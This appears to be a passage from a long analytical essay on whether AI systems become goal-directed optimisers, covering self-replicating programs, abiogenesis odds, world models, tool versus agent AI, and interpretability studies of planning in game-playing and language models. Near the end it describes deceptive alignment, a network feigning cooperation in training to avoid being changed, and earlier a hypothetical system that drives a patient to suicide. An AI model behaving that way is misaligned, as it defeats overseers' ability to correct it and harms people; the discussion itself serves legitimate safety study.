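Interaction beats the crudest random sampling at finding replicators by a factor of about six, but better-chosen random sampling easily beats interaction. One reason is that only 10 of the 256 byte values in the original language are commands, so a typical random program of 64 bytes contains two or three. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction in this system is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. A replicator still needs interaction to take over the soup, because programs that never meet can't overwrite one another.

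The second table is more useful than the 40% figure for judging how common replicators are. Among random programs of the same length in the same language, the share that replicate varies by a factor of about 300 depending on how likely each byte is, so the reference-class problem arises here too, this time with a measured effect.

The choice of language matters even more. In a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise. The shortest one they wrote by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Any particular 25-byte string turns up about once in 10⁶⁰ random tries, although many other replicators of that length may exist. When the researchers put a hand-written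 replicator into either version, its copies often took over quickly, so an environment can support replicators without ever producing one.

Whether a self-replicating program is an optimiser depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A single replicator is fragile because about half the time it comes second in its pair, where the other program may overwrite it, and it cannot detect or repair a bad copy. The soup as a whole is a better candidate. Soups with many different random contents end up full of copies, and if a few copies were replaced with noise, the others would probably overwrite it. The soup is therefore an optimising system in Flint's sense, at least in the runs where replicators take over, although the replicators copy bytes without comparing options.

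Replicators also show signs of improving after they first take over. On a grid of programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first replicators usually copied themselves by a roundabout method that used the processor's temporary storage. Later replicators used the processor's built-in commands for copying blocks of memory, and they replaced the first ones. Selection produced this change without a written objective. However, none of these simulations has produced anything that behaves like a rat, or even clearly like a bacterium looking for oxygen.

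### How quickly life began on Earth

Nobody knows how often chemistry produces replicators. Earth is the only known case, and the best clue is that life appeared early. Oceans existed about 4.4 billion years ago, and Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, begins with fossil evidence that life existed by 3.7 billion years ago. If abiogenesis, the origin of life from lifeless matter, were usually slow, such an early start would seem surprising.

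But people could only find themselves on a planet where life started early enough for them to evolve. Intelligent observers took about four billion years to evolve here, and Kipping puts the end of Earth's habitable period about 0.9 billion years from now. If evolution always takes that long, life has to start early for observers to evolve before their planet becomes uninhabitable. Our existence would then require an early start, even if life rarely starts early elsewhere.

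Kipping's model gives the start of life a constant chance of happening per unit of time. Once life has started, the appearance of observers also has a constant chance per unit of time. Both events must happen within the habitable period T, about 5.3 billion years, because only observers can make the calculation.

Suppose first that both events are typically very slow compared with T. On the few planets where both happen in time, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than T is about equally likely. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2. Let t be the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. The evidence says that life began at some point within t, which also leaves the second wait uncertain by t. The pairs that fit the evidence therefore fill an area of t², and their probability is t² ÷ (T²/2), or 2t²/T². If life instead starts almost at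 once, only the second wait matters, and the probability of the evidence is t/T. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

odds in favour of fast abiogenesis = T ÷ 2t

Kipping derived this formula for cases where t is small enough, and showed that it gives the minimum odds, whatever the rate at which intelligence evolves. With the fossils from 3.7 billion years ago, t is 0.7 and the odds are 3.8 to 1. Carbon isotopes from 4.1 billion years ago, whose biological origin is disputed, raise the odds to 8.7 to 1. If the last common ancestor of all present life lived 4.2 billion years ago, as a recent estimate suggests, the odds are 13 to 1. In his earlier paper, Kipping obtained 2.8 to 1 from undisputed microfossils about 3.5 billion years old.

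If life only had to start at some point in the habitable period, the odds would be T ÷ t, or 26 to 1 for the latest date. Requiring time for observers to evolve as well halves them. The result is fairly stable under other assumptions. It stays at 10 to 1 or above even if an unknown civilisation existed 535 million years ago, and falls to 9 to 1 if life began on Mars and came here later. But it depends heavily on the date of the common ancestor, which Kipping says may not stand up to scrutiny.

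Odds of 13 to 1 measure how much better fast abiogenesis predicts the dates, and a person still has to combine them with what they believed before. Someone who started with even odds should now be about 93% confident that life starts quickly on planets like Earth. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against should be only about 1.3% confident. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) found that prior assumptions dominated its estimate, and that the evidence was compatible with an arbitrarily low probability of abiogenesis.

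The triangle shows that once abiogenesis is slow compared with T, its exact rate no longer affects the calculation. Whether life starts on one Earth-like planet in a hundred or one in 10³⁰, the few planets with observers will have the same spread of dates. The dates can favour fast abiogenesis over slow, but if it is slow, we can't use them to estimate its rate.

Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, similarly concluded that life's early start does not rule out life having originated only once in the universe. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reached a similar view using everything an observer knows, including that they exist. Suppose a universe contains N observers, each with the same tiny chance of having exactly your memories. The chance that someone in that universe has your memories grows in proportion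 to N. But the chance that an observer picked at random is that person is 1/N, so the two effects cancel. On this view, your existence alone is not evidence that the universe is full of life.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects this kind of caution. It argues for judging the probabilities as they stood before life began, when Earth was a typical lifeless planet of its kind, and finds strong to decisive evidence that abiogenesis is fast. This seems to reintroduce the bias that Kipping removed. People study the early Earth because life began there and eventually led to them, so it wasn't chosen at random from lifeless planets.

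Even a firm result about Earth-like planets would not establish how many of them exist, and Kipping stresses that Earth's conditions could be incredibly rare. The result would be even less informative about systems that plan. Kipping's earlier analysis slightly favoured the view that intelligence is rare even where life exists, but the odds were 3 to 2, which is close to no evidence either way. According to Spiegel and Turner, a single case of life that arose independently of ours, on Earth or elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence that abiogenesis is not extremely rare than the fact that our own form of life began early.

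## Whether intelligence makes an optimiser easier to build

Natural selection produced goal-directed animals without any intelligence guiding it, but this took billions of years and a vast number of failures. Intelligence might make optimisers easier to build, either because intelligent builders could find them faster than blind trial and error does, or because an intelligent system, which can already predict and reason, could be easier to turn into an optimiser than an unintelligent one.

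Builders' intelligence makes an optimiser easier to build. A random draw from the ten-state maps almost never produces a strict optimiser of a given ranking, but anyone who understands the task can write one down at once by making each state lead to the next better one and the best state lead to itself. The same understanding helps builders find any other system they want, including one that only answers questions, so it makes optimisers more likely only if builders want them.

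The harder question is whether a system's own intelligence makes it easier to turn into an optimiser.

### The growing-constraints argument

Hägele and colleagues doubt that intelligence makes an optimiser easier to build. They argue that as a model gains broader capabilities, it can get into more states and take more actions. To make steady progress towards a goal, it has to move in a suitable direction from each of those states, so each state adds a constraint. They write in their post that the number of constraints often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state space.

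The heating of a building with ten rooms shows how fast this growth can be. A state is a list of ten temperatures. If each room's temperature can fall into one of ten cells, such as the degrees from 15 to 24, the whole building has 10¹⁰ cells. Suppose the heating moved the temperatures in a random direction from each cell. For short moves, about half of all directions lower the loss, so the chance of making progress from every cell would be 1 in 2 to the power of ten billion, a denominator with about three billion digits.

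But nobody has to choose a direction for each cell separately. Suppose the loss is quadratic, like the one that Hägele and colleagues used when they trained small networks to imitate an optimiser:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is the list of ten temperatures, b is the list of ten targets, and A is a 10-by-10 table of weights. Ten of the weights give the importance of each room's error. Another 45 cover pairs of rooms, for instance how bad it is for two bedrooms to be too cold at once. The remaining 45 weights repeat these, so the 10 targets, 10 single-room weights and 45 pair weights, 65 numbers in all, determine the loss. The weights must make any departure from the targets raise the loss.

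A single rule then covers every cell. The slope of the loss is g = A(x − b), and at each step the system subtracts a small multiple η of the slope from x. The new loss is:

f(x − ηg) = f(x) − η|g|² + ½η² gᵀAg

When η is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the loss falls from every state except the target, where the slope is zero. The rule satisfies all ten billion constraints, and it would also satisfy the larger number that a finer grid would create. So the number of constraints is a poor guide to how much somebody has to specify.

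Some goals have no such short rule. If each cell had its own random loss, unrelated to its neighbours', a system would need something close to a complete list of the cells to determine which way to go. The argument is plausible for such arbitrary losses, but the goals people give machines usually have more structure. The answer to the measure-zero claim similarly depended on treating every rule as equally likely.

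A network learns its rule from examples, and the rule may fail in states unlike those it was trained on. With more dimensions, there are more such states. How often the rule fails in them depends on how well networks generalise, and counting constraints can't establish that.

A combination lock with ten dials has 10¹⁰ settings. Turning each dial towards its correct digit makes progress from any setting, and the rule takes only ten digits to write down. But someone who doesn't know the code can't follow the rule, however few dials the lock has. Missing knowledge makes the task hard, and a more intelligent system is likely to know more.

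### From a world model to a planner

The most useful knowledge for a planner is a world model, an internal representation that predicts the effects of actions. Researchers use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it can refer to predictive models of how an environment changes, video generators or learned simulators, and a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. But a planner needs one that covers the effects of its available actions. An accurate weather forecast alone doesn't help it choose between two actions if neither affects the weather.

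Given a good world model, a programmer needs only an objective and a way of choosing actions to make a planner:

```
best_score = minus infinity
for each possible plan of 20 actions:
    outcome = world_model(present_state, plan)
    if objective(outcome) > best_score:
        best_plan = plan
        best_score = objective(outcome)
do the first action of best_plan, then repeat from the new state
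```

This is a search-based optimiser. It is retargetable because replacing its objective changes its goal without changing what it knows about the world.

The program is short but takes a lot of computation to run. With ten actions to choose from at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to choose its first action.

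If the world has few states, the computer can avoid most of this work by starting from the last step and working backwards, recording the best action in each state at each step. With 1,000 states, this takes 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 predictions. With the 10¹⁰ states of the ten-room building, it takes 2 trillion predictions, or about half an hour at a billion a second, and each additional room multiplies the time by ten. The exponential growth that Hägele and colleagues describe is therefore a real obstacle here, because of the amount of computation it requires.

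Learned shortcuts can greatly reduce the computation that planning requires. If a network picks out the two most promising actions at each step, about a million plans remain. If a network instead estimates how good a position is, the planner can stop after five steps, which leaves 100,000 plans. Using both shortcuts leaves 32, but the planner will miss a good plan that begins with an action the first network did not pick. Such shortcuts are a kind of intelligence, so a more capable system can plan more accurately and with less computation.

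A world model's accuracy matters because errors add up over a plan. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time will get every step of a twenty-step plan right only 36% of the time, compared with 82% if it is correct 99% of the time per step. Searching through many plans makes this worse, since the plan with the highest predicted score may be one the model overrates. A planner with a poor world model will therefore often do badly however much it searches.

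Writing the objective can also be difficult. A chess program can check whether it has won, but nobody has a formula for how well a hospital is run. A system that understands language could make this easier by judging descriptions of hospitals, though its judgement might differ from that of the people who asked for it.

Because little separates a planner from an agent, *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as tools build up planning ability that later agents could use immediately, even though the tools themselves may not be very dangerous. The essay therefore raises the possibility of speeding up research on agents and slowing work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while that ability is still limited. This suggestion depends on the assumption that people will build agents anyway.

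### Tools and agents

A tool AI answers questions or suggests plans and leaves people to act, while an agent AI acts on its own. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than agents, which can act and learn how to learn. He reasons that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, meaning that solving them well involves choosing actions and learning from the results.

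Acting can help a system learn. Suppose a system has to find a number between 1 and 1,024 by asking questions of the form "is it above r?" If it chooses r itself, it can halve the range each time and needs ten questions. If it is given random values of r instead, it needs about 1,500 on average. A system that can choose its own experiments may have a similar advantage over one that learns only from data others collected.

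Commercial incentives also favour building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book that warns against building superintelligent AI, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. This is a reason to expect companies to add whatever a capable model still needs to be an agent, but it doesn't show that the model would become one without those additions.

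*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool might lead to an agent without anyone planning it. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more intelligent than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can recommend this without having goals of its own, because the recommendation answers the request. But its owner can still read the plan and refuse, or ask for the best plan that leaves the tool out.

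A system that can only produce text may still be an agent rather than a tool. In a discussion called *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a participant imagined asking a system to get rid of a patient's disease. The system writes a report so horrifying that the patient commits suicide, as it had predicted, and the disease is gone. Someone replied that such a system is built like an agent because it picks its words for their effect on the reader, whereas a tool would work out the best answer and, separately, the clearest way to present it. The same person admitted becoming less confident that nearly all powerful AI would be tools as the definition of a tool became more specific.

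The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that very capable AI could instead consist of many services, each with a bounded task. One service might design a bridge, another might look for flaws in the design, and a third might estimate the cost, with a person choosing between the results. Each could search hard for a good answer and then stop. None would need a goal that outlasts its task, so a system could have the advantages of planning without being a single agent with a lasting goal.

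A collection of services can still behave like an agent. The departments of a company compete for money and criticise one another, yet the company as a whole may pursue a larger market share for years. People could also build agents even if Drexler's picture is right. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that people who can build safe advanced systems out of tools could probably build dangerous agents by the same methods. Drexler doesn't deny this danger, and in a passage quoted there he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

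### General agents contain world models

The pseudocode shows that a world model is enough, with a few additions, to make a planner. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent can do without one. They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The theorem makes these assumptions:

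- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities never change.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the full state and does not choose its actions at random.
- The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then the desk", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
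- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Anyone who can observe what the agent would do for different goals can then calculate an estimate of P, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07, or about 0.007 for goals a hundred times as deep. So an agent that handles deeper goals must contain a more accurate model, even if it often fails at them.

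The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a green light with probability 0.3, and we want to learn this number from the agent's behaviour. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can pull the left lever and then get the green light at most k times in ten presses, or pull the right lever and then get it more than k times. Its choice of lever shows which result is more likely.

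With k = 2, "more than two" has a probability of 62%, so a perfect agent pulls the right-hand lever. With k = 3, "at most three" has a probability of 65%, so it pulls the left-hand one. It switches at three out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.3. The same test can work on an imperfect agent. Pulling the wrong lever in either case would give it at most 62% of the best possible chance of success, so any agent that always does better than that must switch at three. More presses give a finer estimate, and repeating the test for every state and action gives the whole model.

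The theorem does not apply to agents that are good only at goals about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that, in general, nobody can work out even rough bounds on the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

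Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. His version covers agents that act at random and agents that see only part of the state, if δ is below one half. This proof can't allow a larger δ, because an agent that chose its lever by tossing a coin would achieve at least half of the best possible chance while revealing nothing. He also showed that, for agents that don't act at random, goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough.

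Cifuentes found the result for partly hidden environments somewhat counterintuitive because it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. After its first choice, the agent can achieve the goals in his proof by moving at random for long enough, possibly without knowing that it has succeeded. He noted that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve the goals quickly.

"Contain" has a weak meaning in these theorems. An observer could use the same method to extract the probabilities from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and situation, even though the table makes no predictions and compares no plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. Some researchers have looked directly for planning inside trained networks.

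The theorem shows that competent general agents must contain world models, but it doesn't follow that systems with world models become agents.

A simple count suggests that modelling the environment takes more work than specifying the objective. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 100 combinations of state and action, each with 19 independent transition probabilities, so a full model needs 1,900 numbers. An objective that scores each state needs only 20. Anyone building a general agent has to obtain the 1,900 numbers in some form, so a system that already has them is much closer to being one. This supports the view that intelligence makes an optimiser easier to build, although somebody or something still has to supply the objective and the means of acting on it.

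### Whether ability requires one fixed goal

Making a system better at achieving goals does not in itself give it a single, lasting goal. The agents in the theorem take whatever goal they receive and can get a different one a minute later, whereas Omohundro's chess robot has the same goal for as long as it exists.

A reader's comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the idea that capable minds increasingly pursue some grand goal, because human abilities seem to have grown without one. People have projects and get better at them, the reader writes, but the projects need not serve a common purpose, and new ones will have little to do with the old. An infant has perhaps five possible actions and directs most of them towards food and sleep. An adult can do far more, but it is harder to say what all of it is for. The reader thinks a company like Google is also more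 capable and less unified than when it had fewer than ten employees.

The reader proposed separating two kinds of coherence. Relative coherence is how well the parts of a system work together compared with how well they could. Absolute coherence is the ability to bring many actions or thoughts together for some task. Someone who learns new theorems from a textbook without connecting them to the rest of mathematics becomes able to solve more problems, but their relative coherence falls.

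Another reader replied that some abilities do require a system to keep working toward a goal. To solve a new kind of problem, a system has to break it into parts and keep track of them through a long chain of reasoning. A system without this skill might know a great deal but couldn't solve anything really new, and AI companies are trying to build systems that have it. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to pursue a goal consistently within a task. It is a much weaker reason to expect the same goal to carry over to the next task, since a mathematician can spend three years on one proof and then take up something unrelated.

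A goal can also last while the agent's understanding of it changes. A commenter on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* suggested that an agent's goals might refer to concepts that it refines over time, partly from human feedback. A doctor who wants to do what is best for her patients may keep that aim for forty years while changing her mind about what it involves. People could still influence what such an agent does by correcting its understanding.

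The reader who raised the objection did not think it made AI safe. If people build a house next to an anthill, the ants' preferences about the site won't count for much, whether or not the builders have one overarching purpose. On this view, a system much more capable than people could be dangerous just by having preferences about how things should be. The objection weakens arguments that depend on a system keeping a single goal for its whole existence, such as the argument that it will guard that goal against every change.

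## Whether training and selection push AI systems towards pursuing goals

A programmer can turn a world model into a planner by adding an objective and a search. Developers don't write a neural network's algorithm, but training could still produce an unintended planner because planning helps with the task. A different pressure might act on systems that already have goals. If a system loses money or reward because its goals are inconsistent, a process that reduces those losses may also make the goals more consistent.

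### When training should produce a learned optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues listed conditions under which they expected training to produce a learned optimiser, a network that itself searches for good actions. Some tasks don't need search. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. They used a small model to illustrate how search becomes more useful as situations become more varied.

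Suppose that training can apply P bits of optimisation in Yudkowsky's sense, and that the network will face N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training can spend all its bits on tuning rules, in which case each kind of situation gets P/N. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits every time the network runs. Each situation then gets:

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

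For example, let P be 1,000, and suppose that a search worth x bits takes x² bits to build. The x² formula is invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 bits | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 bits | 31.7 | 16.7 |

The network hardly relies on search when there are two kinds of situation, but relies on it almost entirely when there are sixty, because it can use the same search everywhere, while a rule tuned for one situation is useless in the others. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. A good rule of thumb usually covers many situations, so rules need less tuning than the model implies.

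Limited room to store rules also favours systems that search. Listing the turns through a maze with 1,000 two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits, whereas a few lines of code can find a way through any maze. Training that strongly favours short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if the training used only one maze. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data, and a network of a given size can store only a limited number of separate rules.

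Hubinger and colleagues also thought search is more likely if the network can store intermediate results, or if it has to predict people. People pursue goals, so a network that predicts them may need a way to reason about goals, which it could reuse to choose its own actions.

Other conditions make a learned optimiser less likely to arise. Search takes time to run, so a penalty on running time favours ready-made rules. Learned search is also less useful when the task is narrow or the developers have already built in a search procedure. Finally, a search algorithm may be hard to reach by small steps. Gradient descent keeps changes that lower the loss, and a partly formed search algorithm may not lower it. If every path to a working search passes through networks that do worse, training may never get there, even though the finished search would do very well.

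These considerations conflict, and Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to know which are stronger. But they guessed that a network with no built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search to play chess well. Researchers have since looked inside game-playing networks to see whether they learn to search.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. Its developers had not given it a world model or a planning procedure. The network carries an internal state from one move to the next and updates it three times before each move. The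 state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

Bush and colleagues began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. One kind of probe took the 32 numbers for a square and predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave the square. Both did far better than probes that received only the board, which suggests that the network had computed the information, not the probes.

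The predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. The predicted routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move.

A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along either a short route or a long one. Normally, the network chose the short route. The researchers then added the pattern that a probe associated with "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by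 the long route.

| Layer altered | Player's route | Same, with random patterns | Box's route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network followed the altered plan much more often than random interference would explain. Bush and colleagues also found that the routes became readable around the point in training when the network began to solve more levels if given extra time.

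*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. For each square, certain numbers in the network's state record which way a box there will go. The connections between these numbers encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model, and the network uses them to extend a route one square at a time. When the route meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so that another route can form.

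This network is close to a search-based optimiser. It forms plans, drops the ones that fail and acts on the rest, and its objective is visible in how it builds routes backwards from the targets. But the plans concern only the boxes on the board. The network's structure also suits the puzzle unusually well, and Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

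### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves, which on its own has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version does not, because shallow rules are less likely to solve them.

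For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the internal activity for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the present move should depend on the square where the player's following move will land. Consistent with this, overwriting that square in layer 10 of 15 reduced the odds on the correct move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the one where the present move lands, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

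They also cut single connections. One component in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the following move to the landing square of the present one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting only that link had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Deleting the component's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the player's following move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

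*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies a great deal with the position. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

A network can also find the winning move by looking ahead and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off, for each layer, the move Leela would choose if its computation stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the middle layers chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on the ones Leela solves. In 97% of these puzzles, the part of the network that predicts who will win also predicted a better result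 for Leela after the winning move than after the move it chose.

The winning move in these puzzles was usually a sacrifice, but Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to weaken its bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. The training target would have put almost all its weight on the right move, so a badly chosen objective did not cause the mistakes. Training had produced both a capacity for look-ahead and tendencies strong enough to override it. Anyone who finds a planner inside a network therefore still has to check how much of the network's behaviour the planner controls.

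### Planning in language models

Language models could write coherent text without planning, by choosing each word to suit the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning that a model does not write down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. The same representation must also affect the words in between, so that they lead up to the later word.

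A simple test of whether a language model plans ahead is to have it complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" first. Hanna and Ameisen tried this on Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Hanna and Ameisen also found internal features that represented the planned noun. Switching these off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made models more likely to write "an" where they had previously failed.

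Planning a whole line of verse was much harder. Given the first line of a couplet, the larger models found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time at best. Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, and the largest models switched to it about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had. The models seem to keep track of the rhyme sound and choose a word that fits it near the end of the line. Earlier researchers had found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" shaped the whole second line.

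Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, write rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the internal activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. These two models used the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme throughout, so the information the probe found at the line break was not guiding what they wrote.

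Sub-goals are closer to what worries people about AI than rhymes are. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier text, whose outputs represented the next task. Feeding these outputs into a separate run of the same model made it describe the task in words. The description matched what the model went on to do in about 60% of cases when the outputs were taken at the end of the previous line, and in over 90% when they were taken three tokens before the code began. Another language model judged the matches, giving credit for partial agreement.

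When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the representation from a Python program to a C++ one, the model carried out the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases. This is good evidence of an internal sub-goal that a model can achieve by different means.

However, Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly reads the task from the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and does what remains. On this account, it doesn't need to store the sub-goal as it works. In support of this, when they changed what the heads read from the prompt halfway through a task, the model switched to another task. They also found that models of this size don't reliably keep to a sub-goal when something gets in the way. If their account is right, the goal is mainly in the instructions, so changing the instructions changes it.

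Hanna and Ameisen suggest why ordinary pretraining might produce little planning. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", the next training step still uses the correct text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model does have to continue from its mistakes, and Hanna and Ameisen expect this to put more pressure on models to plan. None of these experiments measured that effect, but they support Hubinger and colleagues' view that the task and the training method matter. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, though the chess and Sokoban results show that a network doesn't have to be large to learn it.

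### Counting the goals that fit the training data

If training does produce a learned optimiser, two goals that lead to the same behaviour will get the same score, because the score depends only on what the network does. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for red things does as well there as one that heads for doors. The two behave differently only later, in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

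Hubinger and colleagues concluded from a counting argument that most learned optimisers that do well in training will have an unintended goal. For example, suppose that ten features always occur together in training, so that every door is also red, tall, wooden and so on, and nothing else has any of these features. An agent could aim for whatever has some particular selection of the ten. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty selections, and aiming for any of them earns a perfect score, but only one of them is "be a door".

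More goals fit the training data if a network can do well in training for strategic reasons. A network with some unrelated goal might understand that it is in training and behave as its developers want so that they don't change it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. A great many long-term goals could give a network a reason to do this.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that counting goals provides no evidence about what gradient descent finds. For example, suppose an image-recognition network has learned to label 1,000 photographs correctly as cats or dogs and is then given 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the new photographs, all compatible with a perfect record on the old ones, but only 5,051 have at most two mistakes. If every labelling were equally likely, networks would practically never reach 98% accuracy on new photographs.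 They can do so because training strongly favours some functions over others.

This reply defeats the argument as long as it relies on a bare count. The same objection applied to the claim that optimisers have measure zero, and it is only fair to apply it here too. A bare count doesn't even favour having goals, since an enormous number of policies made up of reflexes would also get an agent to red doors. But the reply doesn't establish that gradient descent finds the intended goal. For that, one has to ask which goals training favours, and Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons why it might favour the wrong ones:

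- A simple substitute may take less room in the network than the intended goal. With so many substitutes available, some are likely to be simpler.
- A substitute can save computation. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly lowers her chances of reproducing in twenty years' time. Caring about pain directly is much quicker.
- A substitute may come first. An agent has to learn how its actions affect red things or doors before it gains anything from learning how those relate to what its developers want.

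These are claims about the weights in the count, so Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't refute them. They are also informal, and each depends on how the developers train the network. Varied training could weaken them. If training rewards a model for following thousands of different instructions, a model with a fixed goal such as reaching red things will do badly on most of them. Doing what the prompt asks is then one of the simpler goals that fit, and Sen Sharma and colleagues' coding model appears to get its sub-goals from the prompt. The variety that makes search worth learning can therefore also rule out many unintended goals, though not deceptive alignment, because a deceptive network would follow the instructions too.

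### Money pumps

Arguments for a pressure towards coherence usually start with losses like those of Omohundro's traveller, who drove in circles between three cities. In a money pump, an agent with inconsistent preferences loses money through a series of trades. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, strongly enough to pay a dollar for each improvement. If it starts with A, it will pay to trade A for B, B for C and then C for A, which leaves it with A again and three dollars less.

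1. It pays a dollar to swap A for B.
2. It pays a dollar to swap B for C.
3. It pays a dollar to swap C for A.

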